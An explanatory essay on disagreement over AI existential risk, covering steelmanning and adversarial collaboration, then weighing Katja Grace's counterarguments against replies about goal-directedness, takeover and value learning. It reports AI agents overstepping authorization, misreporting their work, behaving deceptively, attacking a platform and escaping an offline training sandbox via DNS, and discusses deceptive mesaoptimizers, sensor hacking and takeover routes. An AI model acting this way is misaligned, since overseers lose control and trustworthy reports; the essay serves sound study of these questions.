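# Attempts to State the Other Side's Strongest Case on AI Risk

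## What stating an opponent's case involves

People who study artificial intelligence disagree widely about whether it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 forecasters and AI specialists for the probability that AI would cause one by 2100. The initial answers ranged from one in a billion to 65%.

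People on one side of the AI risk dispute occasionally try to write down the other side's best case. Some do it alone, in an essay or a numbered list of premises, while others draft a text with their opponents. Writers often use several names for this exercise interchangeably, but a text can succeed at one version of the task and fail at another.

### The argument in dispute

The case for worry relies on a few technical terms. A system is goal-directed if it picks actions because they bring about some outcome. A chess program that gives up its queen to force checkmate is goal-directed within the game, while a spell-checker hardly is. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what its developers or humanity intend.

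The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals (the things an agent pursues for their own sake) can vary independently, so an extremely intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, however pointless or destructive. This is a claim about what is possible and by itself gives no reason to think bad goals are likely. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. Rosenberg and colleagues give the examples of acquiring resources, avoiding destruction and avoiding interference from other agents.

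Together, these terms form a rough argument. Companies build goal-directed systems far more capable than people, and alignment fails for some of them. If the orthogonality thesis is true, nobody can count on the systems' intelligence to correct their goals. If instrumental convergence is true, those systems have reason to take resources and resist shutdown even when their goals have nothing to do with human beings. Critics have disputed every step of this argument, and its defenders don't all put it the same way, so it is hard to state a single case for either side.

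### The camps

Concerned people think AI has a substantial chance of causing existential catastrophe. Skeptics think such a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that the arguments for it are poor. Optimists expect AI to become very capable and to go well for humanity, so they may agree with the concerned about how powerful AI will become and with the skeptics about how dangerous it is. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI-risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, uses the ruder names "doomer" and "boomer", and remarks that the divisions persist although both sides want to avoid a catastrophe.

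Rosenberg and colleagues used probability thresholds to define their two groups. The skeptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament, and the concerned participants were people the researchers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Although the recruitment was designed to separate the groups, their opening forecasts nearly overlapped, with a high of 3% among the skeptics and a low of 4% among the concerned.

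The two camps' attitudes overlap more than their forecasts do. Many of the skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, according to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study. One skeptic, under the alias Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another put the opposing camp's name in scare quotes because people who think extinction is unlikely can also be concerned about it.

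Forecasts also depend on the definition of catastrophe. The study counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, which it defined as world output below a trillion dollars a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live under AI systems that hold all the power would not count. One concerned participant lowered a forecast partly for this reason, moving some probability from catastrophe to "takeover". Someone can therefore give a low forecast and still worry a good deal about outcomes the definition excludes, so a writer who sees only the number may misdescribe that person's view.

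### Charity and steelmanning

The oldest relevant idea, the principle of charity, comes from the philosophy of language. N. L. Wilson introduced it in 1959 when discussing how to work out what a proper name refers to, and Donald Davidson later made it central to his account of how anyone could come to understand the speaker of an unknown language. Davidson saw charity as a condition of understanding anybody, not as a kindness. An interpreter who supposes that a speaker believes mostly absurd things can't tell what the speaker's words mean, so the interpreter has to presume some good sense. W. V. O. Quine gave a similar rule, reproduced on a teaching page at Lander University, that translators should suspect a hidden difference of language when an assertion looks startlingly false.

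In everyday argument, the principle of charity is more modest. It means choosing the most reasonable reading when someone's words allow more than one. "An advanced AI will want to survive" could be a claim about machine feelings or a claim that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. A charitable skeptic picks the second reading, which is also what most people concerned about AI risk mean.

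Steelmanning goes further by constructing the strongest possible version of a position, whether or not its holders would put it that way. The word plays on "straw man", a weak version of a view that someone sets up to knock down. Word Spy's *steel man*, an entry in an online dictionary of new words, traces the expression to a 2003 forum post, where it was little more than a joke about a straw man grown too big. The current sense appears in Luke Muehlhauser's *Better Disagreement* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong.

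Muehlhauser adopted a ladder of disagreement from the programmer and essayist Paul Graham that runs from name-calling through contradiction and counterargument to refuting an opponent's central point. He then added a rung proposed by a blogger called Black Belt Bayesian, which is to repair the opponent's argument and refute the repaired version. On this view, refuting what the other person said is enough only for someone who just wants to win, because finding the truth requires dealing with the best argument that person could have made.

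Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) clearly distinguishes charity from steelmanning. Charity applies only when the words are ambiguous and means choosing among meanings the speaker might have had, while steelmanning deliberately changes the argument, even if its meaning is clear. The post treats this as a reason to distrust steelmanning, and several people whose views on AI others have tried to improve also distrust it.

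Definitions of *steelman* disagree about how far one may change an opponent's argument. Merriam-Webster defines it in terms of the strongest case one can imagine an opponent making, which still ties the argument to what the opponent might say. The blogger Chana Messinger, in a 2012 post that Word Spy quotes, wanted the best form of the argument "even if it's not the one they presented."

One reader of *Better Disagreement* commented that nobody can be sure of having built a steelman until the opponent admits that it beats the original. Most steelmen are never tested this way, since the person who judges the improvement is usually the person who made it. Another reader defended steelmanning as a private exercise, because after strengthening an argument in your own head, you may find you can't answer it.

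### The ideological Turing test

In a 2011 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan responded to a claim by Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted the claim and noticed that it could be tested. He adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. In Caplan's version, a person tries to pass as a believer in a view they reject, and people who hold that view do the judging.

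Caplan proposed that he join a chat room with five liberal social scientists, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who isn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, before an audience of libertarians. Under this test, whoever fools more voters understands the other side better. Caplan added that a fair comparison needs people of the same kind, so intellectuals should be compared with other intellectuals in the same field.

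The choice of judges matters a great deal. One commenter under the post predicted that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals more easily than he would fool conservatives. If that is right, when a writer concerned about AI risk summarizes the skeptics' case, praise from readers who share that concern is weak evidence that skeptics would accept the summary as their own view.

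In an early attempt, Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, wrote a set of liberal arguments and then reviewed the results in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011). More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. Somin partly blamed the set-up, because his readers already knew his politics and were on their guard. He also thought he had left out too much of the aggressive rhetoric that real advocates use. A writer can therefore get the arguments right and still fail on tone. Another of Caplan's commenters objected to the whole idea because a good mimic can reproduce a camp's phrases without understanding why anyone finds them convincing.

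An invented example shows how a good steelman can fail this test. Suppose a skeptic says: "People have predicted doom from new technology again and again. A seven-step story isn't evidence, so I put the risk near zero." A writer concerned about AI risk finds this weak, since nobody would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true. Wanting to be fair, she writes what she considers a better argument: "Companies can't sell systems that disobey their customers, so commercial pressure will make alignment research advance as fast as capabilities, and the first superhuman systems will be aligned." Her version includes a mechanism that people can investigate, and a concerned reader may well find it harder to answer than the original.

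However, real skeptics of this kind would probably pick out the new paragraph if it were mixed in with their own statements. It assumes that superhuman goal-directed systems are coming and that alignment is the problem to solve, and it is the sort of multi-step forecast that the original speaker refused to trust. The concerned writer has produced a respectable argument for low risk, but it is one that a different skeptic, or possibly an optimist, would make. A plain report of the track record of doom predictions would easily have passed as a real skeptic's statement, though she would have thought it a poor argument.

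### Adversarial collaboration

Adversarial collaboration involves both sides from the start, whereas a writer can prepare a steelman or an ideological Turing test entry without involving the other side until the judging. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method, and *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes it as an approach in which both parties agree on empirical tests and conduct them with the help of an arbiter. Their dispute was over the conjunction effect, the tendency to judge, for example, that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig held that the error goes away when the question asks how many such women there are instead of how probable it is. Kahneman disagreed, and Barbara Mellers was the arbiter. The method was older than the three believed, and four months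 later the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) to acknowledge that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already done something similar.

Kahneman did not expect adversarial collaboration to convert anyone. In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalled a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. He would get that result, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed an experiment to test his theory, he did the same. People can explain a surprise that they could not have anticipated, which he called the "15 IQ point benefit". The protocol he later worked out with Hertwig allows for this. Both sides accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive,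 each may propose a further experiment once the results are known, and the mediator keeps careful records of who predicted what.

According to Kahneman, the method improves the quality of disputes. Critics usually write a "summary caricature" of the target, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare victory, which is hard to do to a co-author. Kahneman spent six or seven years on a paper with Gary Klein, who admires expert intuition as much as Kahneman distrusts it. They agreed on three conditions under which such intuition deserves trust, though neither changed his basic outlook.

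He also described a version without an experiment, which he offered to two critics instead of an exchange of hostile replies. The joint piece opened with what the parties agreed on and then gave their conflicting views topic by topic. That format matters for AI risk because no experiment today can settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues adapted the method to this problem. Their definition formally requires each side to show that it can describe the other's views fairly, which was not central to the 2001 paper. The two sides must then agree in advance on the evidence that would move each toward the other. Instead of a decisive experiment, participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute. They concentrated on questions that will be resolved by 2030.

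### Acceptance, strength and effect

A reader can judge any attempt to state an opponent's case by asking whether the people it describes would accept the wording, whether it is their strongest case, and whether it changed anyone's understanding or their estimate of the risk.

Acceptance is the easiest to check, since one can ask, but it is harder to decide whom to ask. Skeptics disagree about what AI will be able to do and why it won't kill everyone, and concerned people disagree about which disaster is likeliest. One prominent skeptic's approval of a summary therefore shows only that it fits that skeptic's view. Acceptance is also easy to get when the wording is vague. Many skeptics would endorse "people have always controlled their tools", though it leaves out nearly everything that the better skeptics have argued.

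Someone who holds a view and an opponent who states it will disagree about which version is strongest, because the holder thinks the best version succeeds and the opponent thinks even that version fails. There is no neutral judge to settle the disagreement. As a rough guide, a strong statement uses the considerations that the view's ablest holders rely on and responds to the objections its author knows about. The invented steelman about commercial pressure responds well to known objections but makes little use of the considerations those holders rely on.

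Changes of mind are the hardest result to trace to a cause. Six of the eleven concerned participants in the 2023 study lowered their forecasts while it ran, but three of the six credited how governments and the public were responding to AI risk, not anything a skeptic had told them. People can also understand the other side better without changing their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two groups learned to summarize each other's views well but converged very little.

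On Econlib, Caplan argued that if someone can explain a position correctly and still reject it, the position is less likely to be true. When both sides can explain each other's position and neither changes its mind, this rule counts against both positions and doesn't settle which side should change. Kahneman held that people believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion, so refuting a reason doesn't change the belief. If he was right even half the time, an accurate and powerful statement of the other side's case could leave every estimate of AI risk unchanged, and that would be poor evidence that anyone had stated the case badly.

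## Katja Grace's counterarguments about what AI systems would want

Katja Grace founded and is lead researcher at AI Impacts, a research project that forecasts the effects of human-level AI. On 31 August 2022 the project published her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which sets out sixteen holes in the usual argument for expecting catastrophe from AI ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

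Grace wrote her counterarguments as a member of the community that worries about AI. A few months later, in an interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini for their newsletter *Future Matters*, she said that she had joined the community in 2009 and had probably grown more worried since, because AI was advancing faster than she had expected. She put the chance of doom at 7%, or perhaps 10%. She reached 7% by estimating the probability of each part of the argument and combining them. The 10% was closer to a gut forecast, which she suspected the earlier number had influenced. Both figures fall between those of the skeptics' and concerned groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues.

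Grace warned readers that the essay contained the objections that had occurred to her and was not a literature review. She planned to read other people's arguments later. She used "gap" to mean a place where she didn't know what belonged, and she thought some of the gaps could probably be filled.

### The basic case and its reception

Grace assembled the argument she was attacking from countless conversations with people who worry about AI, and from some reading. It has three steps:

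1. If people build superhuman AI systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behavior is worth money, and training may produce it even when nobody intends it. "Coherence arguments" may also imply that somewhat goal-directed systems become more so over time.
2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Useful goals that aren't lethal are hard to find, because most goals give a reason to control everything and because values that almost match human ones may still produce a worthless future. Lethal goals that are useful for a while, such as "maximize company revenue", are easy to find. And even with an acceptable goal in hand, nobody knows how to give it to a powerful AI.
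3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. They could take control from people quickly, through superior technology and scheming or a cycle of self-improvement, or gradually, by accumulating power and resources.

In the interview, Grace credited the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith with a much more elaborate version of the argument. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, called her version roughly the case they would make themselves. Both were then about to begin doctorates in computer science at Berkeley, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile pages *Erik Jenner* and *Johannes Treutlein*. Both now do safety research at AI companies, Jenner at Google DeepMind and Treutlein at Anthropic, according to profiles also titled *Erik Jenner* and *Johannes Treutlein* from MATS, a program that trains safety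 researchers.

They wanted to define goal-directedness by a system's behavior, regardless of its internal workings. They also wanted the argument not to depend on systems "somewhat" better than one person because, they argued, companies will keep building stronger ones until some could disempower humanity. With those changes, they claimed, most of the gaps Grace identified disappear or already have answers elsewhere. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reply on LessWrong, examined each of the three claims for a reason to abandon it and kept all three.

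So some of the people whose argument Grace outlines accept her account of it, although Jenner and Treutlein don't think it presents their strongest case. Skeptics may be less likely to recognize their own views in her counterarguments. She grants at the start that superhuman systems may arrive, which Jenner and Treutlein say many skeptics would dispute.

Grace follows every gap with a short picture of how the world might look if the gap matters, which is unusual for an essay of this kind. Because these pictures describe what companies will sell and how it will behave, they can turn out wrong, and readers can watch for that in a way they can't with an objection such as "the concept is vague." Six of the sixteen gaps concern what AI systems would want. The others concern whether the systems could take control and whether the same argument would count against corporations.

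### Whether the systems would be goal-directed

Grace suspects that "goal-directed" changes its meaning partway through the argument. The meaning that makes most goals dangerous is utility maximization, in which an agent always does whatever scores highest on one fixed ranking of outcomes, given its beliefs. Instrumental convergence follows for many such agents, even when their goals look compatible. Suppose one agent wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the agents compete for it with each other and with everyone else who needs it.

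No physical system can maximize utility, because the computation is intractable. Grace calls anything that pushes toward a goal without maximizing a "pseudo-agent". Pseudo-agents fall on a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, much further along, a system that upgrades your house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees. People may not be very far along this spectrum, though far enough to be alarming. "Weak pseudo-agents" behave less like maximizers than people do and could still be useful. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It would do the job reliably, but it wouldn't discover strange new ways to get a tidy house, and none of its rules would lead it to consider improving itself.

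Grace expects the market to favor AI systems with enough agency to get users most of what they want, but not so much that the side effects put users off. A system that works out its own strategy saves a person the trouble. But if maximizers do terrible damage when their goals are slightly off, milder versions should do milder damage, and customers will notice. She observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

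Coherence arguments support the opposite conclusion. On this view, a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to repair those preferences, and enough repairs will turn it into a maximizer. Grace accepts that there is some pressure to make these repairs but questions where it leads. For example, a creature might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it sensibly decides to value them equally. But it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally while still preferring apples to bananas and pears to apples, so it is as incoherent as before. Grace guesses that such repairs are rarer than helpful ones, but she doesn't know.

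Jenner and Treutlein avoid the question of maximization by defining a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective. The danger then depends on how hard the objective is. Driving a car from one place to another requires nothing alarming. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, use new methods, and Jenner and Treutlein think most of those methods include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect customers to keep asking for harder things. For example, an AI that wins elections by placing advertisements has a harder job once the other party has one too.

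On the point that customers would notice the damage, Jenner and Treutlein agree that people won't build what they know will end in catastrophe, but they worry about harm that trial and error reveals too late. Things might get worse so gradually that nobody notices, or safety methods might work up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail.

The *Cruxes* post concedes that the first very capable systems may be pseudo-agents, but argues that rapid, intelligent self-modification will later produce the dangerous ones. Such an AI either keeps cycling through the same changes, which wouldn't be very smart, or reaches a fixed point where it sees nothing left worth changing. It will then look coherent to itself and, because it is smarter than people, to people as well. This inference is weak, because a fixed point only means that the system makes no further changes. Grace's tidying machine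 is at a fixed point from the day it is switched on. The post is more useful on what would undercut its own view. If pseudo-agents build other pseudo-agents in a large economy, without explosive self-modification, then trust and reliability may favor less agency.

Jenner and Treutlein have the better reply, since it needs no theory of how minds become more coherent. But a new way of reaching an objective isn't always dangerous. A program that screens a billion molecules and finds a vaccine has done what no person could, without seizing control of anything. Jenner and Treutlein allow that safe ways of reaching hard objectives should exist, and that people could in principle build systems that use them, but they say nobody currently knows how to do it when the objective is hard enough. That is a claim about getting the goals right, which is the second step of the argument. If "goal-directed"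 means only "gets things done", the first step is easy to accept but adds very little to the argument.

Grace also asks how strong these forces are. If coherence puts pressure on machines to become more like maximizers, the risk depends on how fast that happens in a given system and how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster. That threshold lies somewhere between no goal-directedness and perfect maximization. Nobody has measured either the speed or the threshold, so we don't know whether the pressure would make a system goal-directed enough to cause a disaster.

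Jenner and Treutlein answer partly by setting timing aside, because they are asking whether humanity ever reaches a lasting safe state, and a slow force may still prevail. They also think it would be hard to use AI to stop anyone else from ever building a system that destroys the world, so hard that any plan for it would be dangerous by default. They admit that they rely on intuition here and have no quantitative argument. Grace's objection still holds. She told van der Merwe and Stafforini that almost every part of the case needs to be more quantitative, and that people in her circles tend to treat a force as either infinitely intense or zero.

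### Whether their goals would be bad

People's values differ, and even one person might end up with different values depending on how a long period of reflection went. Grace therefore treats human values as a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fall inside it, the result should be no worse on average than letting some other human decide the long-run future. A wider region surrounds it where outside incentives are enough to secure good behavior, as they are for most nasty people most of the time, though she expects that region to shrink as an agent gets more capable. Imperfect alignment therefore doesn't by itself imply doom. Grace describes a world where the gap between the two matters: superintelligent systems are everywhere, and someone who heard only what one of them intended couldn't tell whether it was an AI or a human.

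For one kind of error Jenner and Treutlein simply agree, and a few lines of algebra show why. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the value the AI assigns to it, and suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount ε. The AI chooses outcome a, which scores highest on U′, while the truly best outcome is b. Then

U(a) ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the AI ranks a at least as high as b. So the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best available.

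This guarantee requires the error to be small for every outcome. Jenner and Treutlein expect an AI's learned values to be nearly perfect in situations people find easy to judge and completely wrong in some others, so the average error would be tiny but the largest would be enormous. In their main example, an AI hacks all the sensors, so everyone believes things are fine when they are not. If the AI learned its goals from human approval, the hack scores very well on U′ and terribly on U. A strong optimizer searches for high scores on U′, so it tends to find the cases where the error is large. This is their best reply, and it also explains why disagreement among humans is a poor guide to the danger, since nearly all humans, whatever their values, would object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them.

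Grace uses d for the distance between an AI's values and the ones its developers trained it to have. She knows of two things that could make d large: the limited number of training examples and a "misaligned mesaoptimizer", a trained system that has goals of its own, understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own. If such a system can arise, d could be almost anything. If developers avoid this, Grace finds it plausible that d is very small, because humans seem to learn much of their values from examples too, and an AI can have more examples. She also can't think of a utility function that is close enough to a human one to survive a lot of training but would still be disastrous.

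The hacked sensors are a fair answer to that challenge. Jenner and Treutlein also doubt that a shortage of examples is the main difficulty. Even if an AI perfectly predicted which of two outcomes people would say they preferred, having it optimize for that would be unsafe, because people can be fooled about what they are choosing between. They also point out that Grace gives no reason to think pretending systems are unlikely. They expect a serious problem unless researchers find specific countermeasures, and aren't sure how hard those are to find. *Cruxes* adds that developers can't directly choose an AI's utility function, and that bringing its goals close to human ones may require reverse-engineering the brain circuits behind social instincts. The critics have the stronger argument here, since a small d depends on avoiding the failure they fear most.

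Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. An AI whose values lacked one component, such as boredom, might prefer a future in which a single perfect moment repeats forever. Grace replies that this shows only what happens when someone sets a component to zero. By that standard human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace thinks the argument dates from a time when writing down the values seemed closer to the plan, and that people remembered the conclusion without revising it for systems that learn.

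Both replies make the same objection to the analogy. A face generator produces more faces like those it was trained on, but superhuman performance means going beyond the training examples. The obvious way to do that is to search for whatever a trained judge scores highest, and Jenner and Treutlein note that the image a face-recognizing program scores highest is not a face. *Cruxes* describes a hypothetical AI that tries prompt after prompt on an image generator, looking for the "best" picture, until the results are so unlike the training data that its judgment of "best" is no longer reliable.

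That is true of any system that searches hard for whatever a learned judge scores highest, but capable AI may not have to work that way. Someone who loves music doesn't seek out the sound that most strongly stimulates the auditory nerve. An AI could likewise use learned values to choose among fairly ordinary plans, and the results might look more like Grace's generated faces than like the monstrous image that scores highest. The faces therefore show that learning can capture a complicated human concept, but they leave open what happens when a powerful system acts on it.

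Finally, Grace doubts that AI systems' goals would reach far enough into the future. A person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Similarly, taking over the world makes sense only for agents who care a good deal about distant outcomes. People often have goals some years ahead but rarely a hundred, so customers may not want systems with very long-term goals. It also isn't clear that training on short tasks produces such goals.

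Jenner and Treutlein think people do have goals that stretch over a century. They put more weight on the argument that if an AI could take over within a year, takeover may be the natural way to achieve goals only a few years off. This works for readers who already believe takeover could be that quick, which Grace disputes in the next part of her essay. Even for those readers, the argument doesn't apply to a system whose goals extend only to the end of an afternoon. *Cruxes* agrees that short-sighted systems would be much easier to control, but expects self-modification to amplify any long-term component they contain. Grace's objection here seems stronger than her others about goals, at least while developers keep the tasks short.

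### Two of her pictures in 2025 and 2026

To illustrate the gap about forces of unknown strength, the essay describes a scenario in which demand is mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, OpenAI's text and image generators, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. In this scenario, vaguely agentic systems are common but cause little trouble, and the few systems at least as agentic as humans make up a small part of the economy.

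By September 2026 OpenAI was working on a quite different system, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human assistance. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* classes it with systems that plan, use software tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

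A developer's plans show which way a leading company expected the market to go, but they are only indirect evidence of demand and don't show what share of use goes to agents. Grace also seems too calm about the agents themselves. Earlier in the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents launched an unauthorized attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity exercise, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Still, none of these systems is known to be anything like a utility maximizer, and the scarcity of utility maximizers was the core of Grace's argument.

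OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a similar account in The New York Times. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives the fullest list of faults. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work.

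The decision supports Grace on one point. She predicted that side effects would make very high levels of agency unattractive, and here a company gave up a launch because its product went beyond its instructions. Jain also said that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Jenner and Treutlein could also cite this as support, because they expected the trouble to grow as people gave AI systems harder things to do.

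Grace's other picture matches the evidence less well. In it, training fits human values closely, so AI systems trained to care about what specific humans care about usually pretty much do. "We basically get what we trained for," she wrote. OpenAI wanted a model that stayed within its authorization and described its work truthfully, but in some tests the model did neither. On 20 September, an agent based on a different model was supposed to work offline during training, but it used a weakness in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the already released GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software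 suppliers in simulation.

*School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper, had pointed the same way. It studies models that learn to score well on a task without doing it properly. According to its subtitle, hacking harmless tasks generalizes to misaligned behavior. If so, training can teach models much more than its designers intended.

Grace wrote "usually," so some failures are consistent with her claim. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra contain no failure rates, and a model could misreport its work in a few tests while behaving well in most. She was also imagining systems trained to have human-like goals, whereas developers train these agents largely to finish jobs. And overstepping permission is very different from wanting an outcome as bad as an empty universe. But Grace expected d to shrink with more data, and newer models did worse than older ones in both comparisons. A false report of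 finished work is also the kind of error that Jenner and Treutlein described, since it looks good to the person reading it.

According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning (training by reward). A better test score for the next version would fit Grace's expectation that more training brings the goals closer, but it would fit equally well if the model had learned which false reports its testers can detect.

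## Katja Grace's counterarguments about whether AI systems could take control

Even if training leaves some superhuman systems with goals that no human would endorse, those systems would still have to overpower people, who own the computers, factories and weapons. The third part of Grace's essay describes nine gaps in the argument that they could, and the fourth applies the whole argument for AI risk to corporations instead.

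Jenner and Treutlein answered the nine arguments together rather than one by one. They took most of them as reasons to think that a system slightly more capable than one person might not endanger humanity as a whole. They replied that companies will keep building stronger systems until some can overpower everyone, so the weakness of earlier systems only delays the danger.

That reply holds if the rest of the world stays the same. In the comments on their post, a reader objected that people will get better at controlling AI as they gain experience, and may use some AI systems to keep others in check. Weapons have made a single soldier far more powerful over the centuries, yet no lone soldier can take over even a small city, because other people have weapons too. Anyone plotting a coup also has to trust fellow plotters who are breaking their own promises. One of the two authors agreed that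 their post hadn't addressed this well. He still worried that AI might improve too fast for society to adapt, or that AI systems might stay within the law while people slowly lost the ability to get what they wanted. Most of Grace's nine gaps concern how much time and bargaining power people would have, so they bear on this point.

### Power that comes from society

Introductions to AI risk often argue that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent than humans would therefore dominate them. Grace thinks individual intelligence accounts for little of human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from what earlier people discovered and passed on, and from the banks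 and networks that let enormous numbers of people coordinate. Grace adds that modern geniuses live much like everybody else.

A machine as intelligent as one person would be about as powerful as that person if it had no other advantages, but it probably would have some. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at extracting what humanity already knows and at coordinating with one another. She admits that the conclusion that AI systems could take control may therefore still hold.

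The gap counts more against a sudden takeover by one system. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace estimates that people are off by a factor of about a hundred thousand if they expect a system a bit smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. A system twice as smart as anyone else wouldn't get technology twice as good, though it could buy more of the technology that everyone shares.

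Grace gives an exception in a note. If no mathematician can solve a problem, a thousand mathematicians may not solve it either, so the first AI to solve it would surpass the best person and all of society at once. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, thought AI research was such a field, because most recent progress had come from a few basic insights by a small number of people. Companies that can run one AI researcher can also run a hundred thousand copies of it if they have enough chips, so Grace's factor of a hundred thousand protects people only while chips are scarce.

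She also expects AI systems to sell their labor in the economy, as households do, instead of building up a private stock of inventions. Their work would then benefit everyone, and their owners would collect the pay. An AI that writes advertisements might slip in something that serves its own goals, but it wouldn't get rich. The *Cruxes* post replied that keeping AI systems this poor would take harsh rules, enforced worldwide, against a strong commercial interest in cooperating with them. Authorities would even have to detect whether an AI was blackmailing a powerful person. That is a fair account of what Grace's picture would require in the long run, but it is less of a problem at the start, when AI systems own nothing and have no legal rights, and people would have to decide to change that.

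### Tools, trust and headroom

Grace also argues that AI makes people more capable. A system that produced art on its own in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. If people can always use the latest capabilities as tools, independent agents may never get far ahead of them.

Grace acknowledges that agents have some advantages. It may be impossible to train certain tools without also producing an agent, and an agent can consider the final goal at every step. An agent also doesn't have to pause to use a separate tool, though this matters mainly for small, quick tasks. For example, someone who multiplies well in their head may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone can get out a calculator before a large financial decision.

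A commenter on the AI Impacts page answered that if an AI is better than a human, then two AI systems are better than a human working with one. Another reader pointed to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job speeds up by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

When p, the share of the work done by tools, is 0.9, even infinitely fast tools make the job only ten times faster, because the person's tenth still takes the same time. An agent that also does the remaining tenth has no such limit. Grace's calculator example therefore holds up for slow, important decisions but is less convincing where rivals are racing each other.

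Distrust of AI systems might still keep people in charge. Since nobody can verify an AI system's goals, employers take a risk by using one even if it is perfectly aligned. Grace expects them to prefer people with tools wherever trust matters and the agent isn't hugely better. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to drop the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over this kind of doubt supports her view. But its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already out, so distrust delayed one product without sending customers back to human workers.

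Grace's fourth gap is "headroom", or how far it is possible to outperform humans. No machine can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe. Forks may already be 95% as good as forks can be, and chaos may prevent even a superb forecaster from predicting the weather much further ahead. She guesses there is a lot of headroom overall, but imagines a world without much, where superhuman prosecutors face superhuman defense lawyers and verdicts come out as before.

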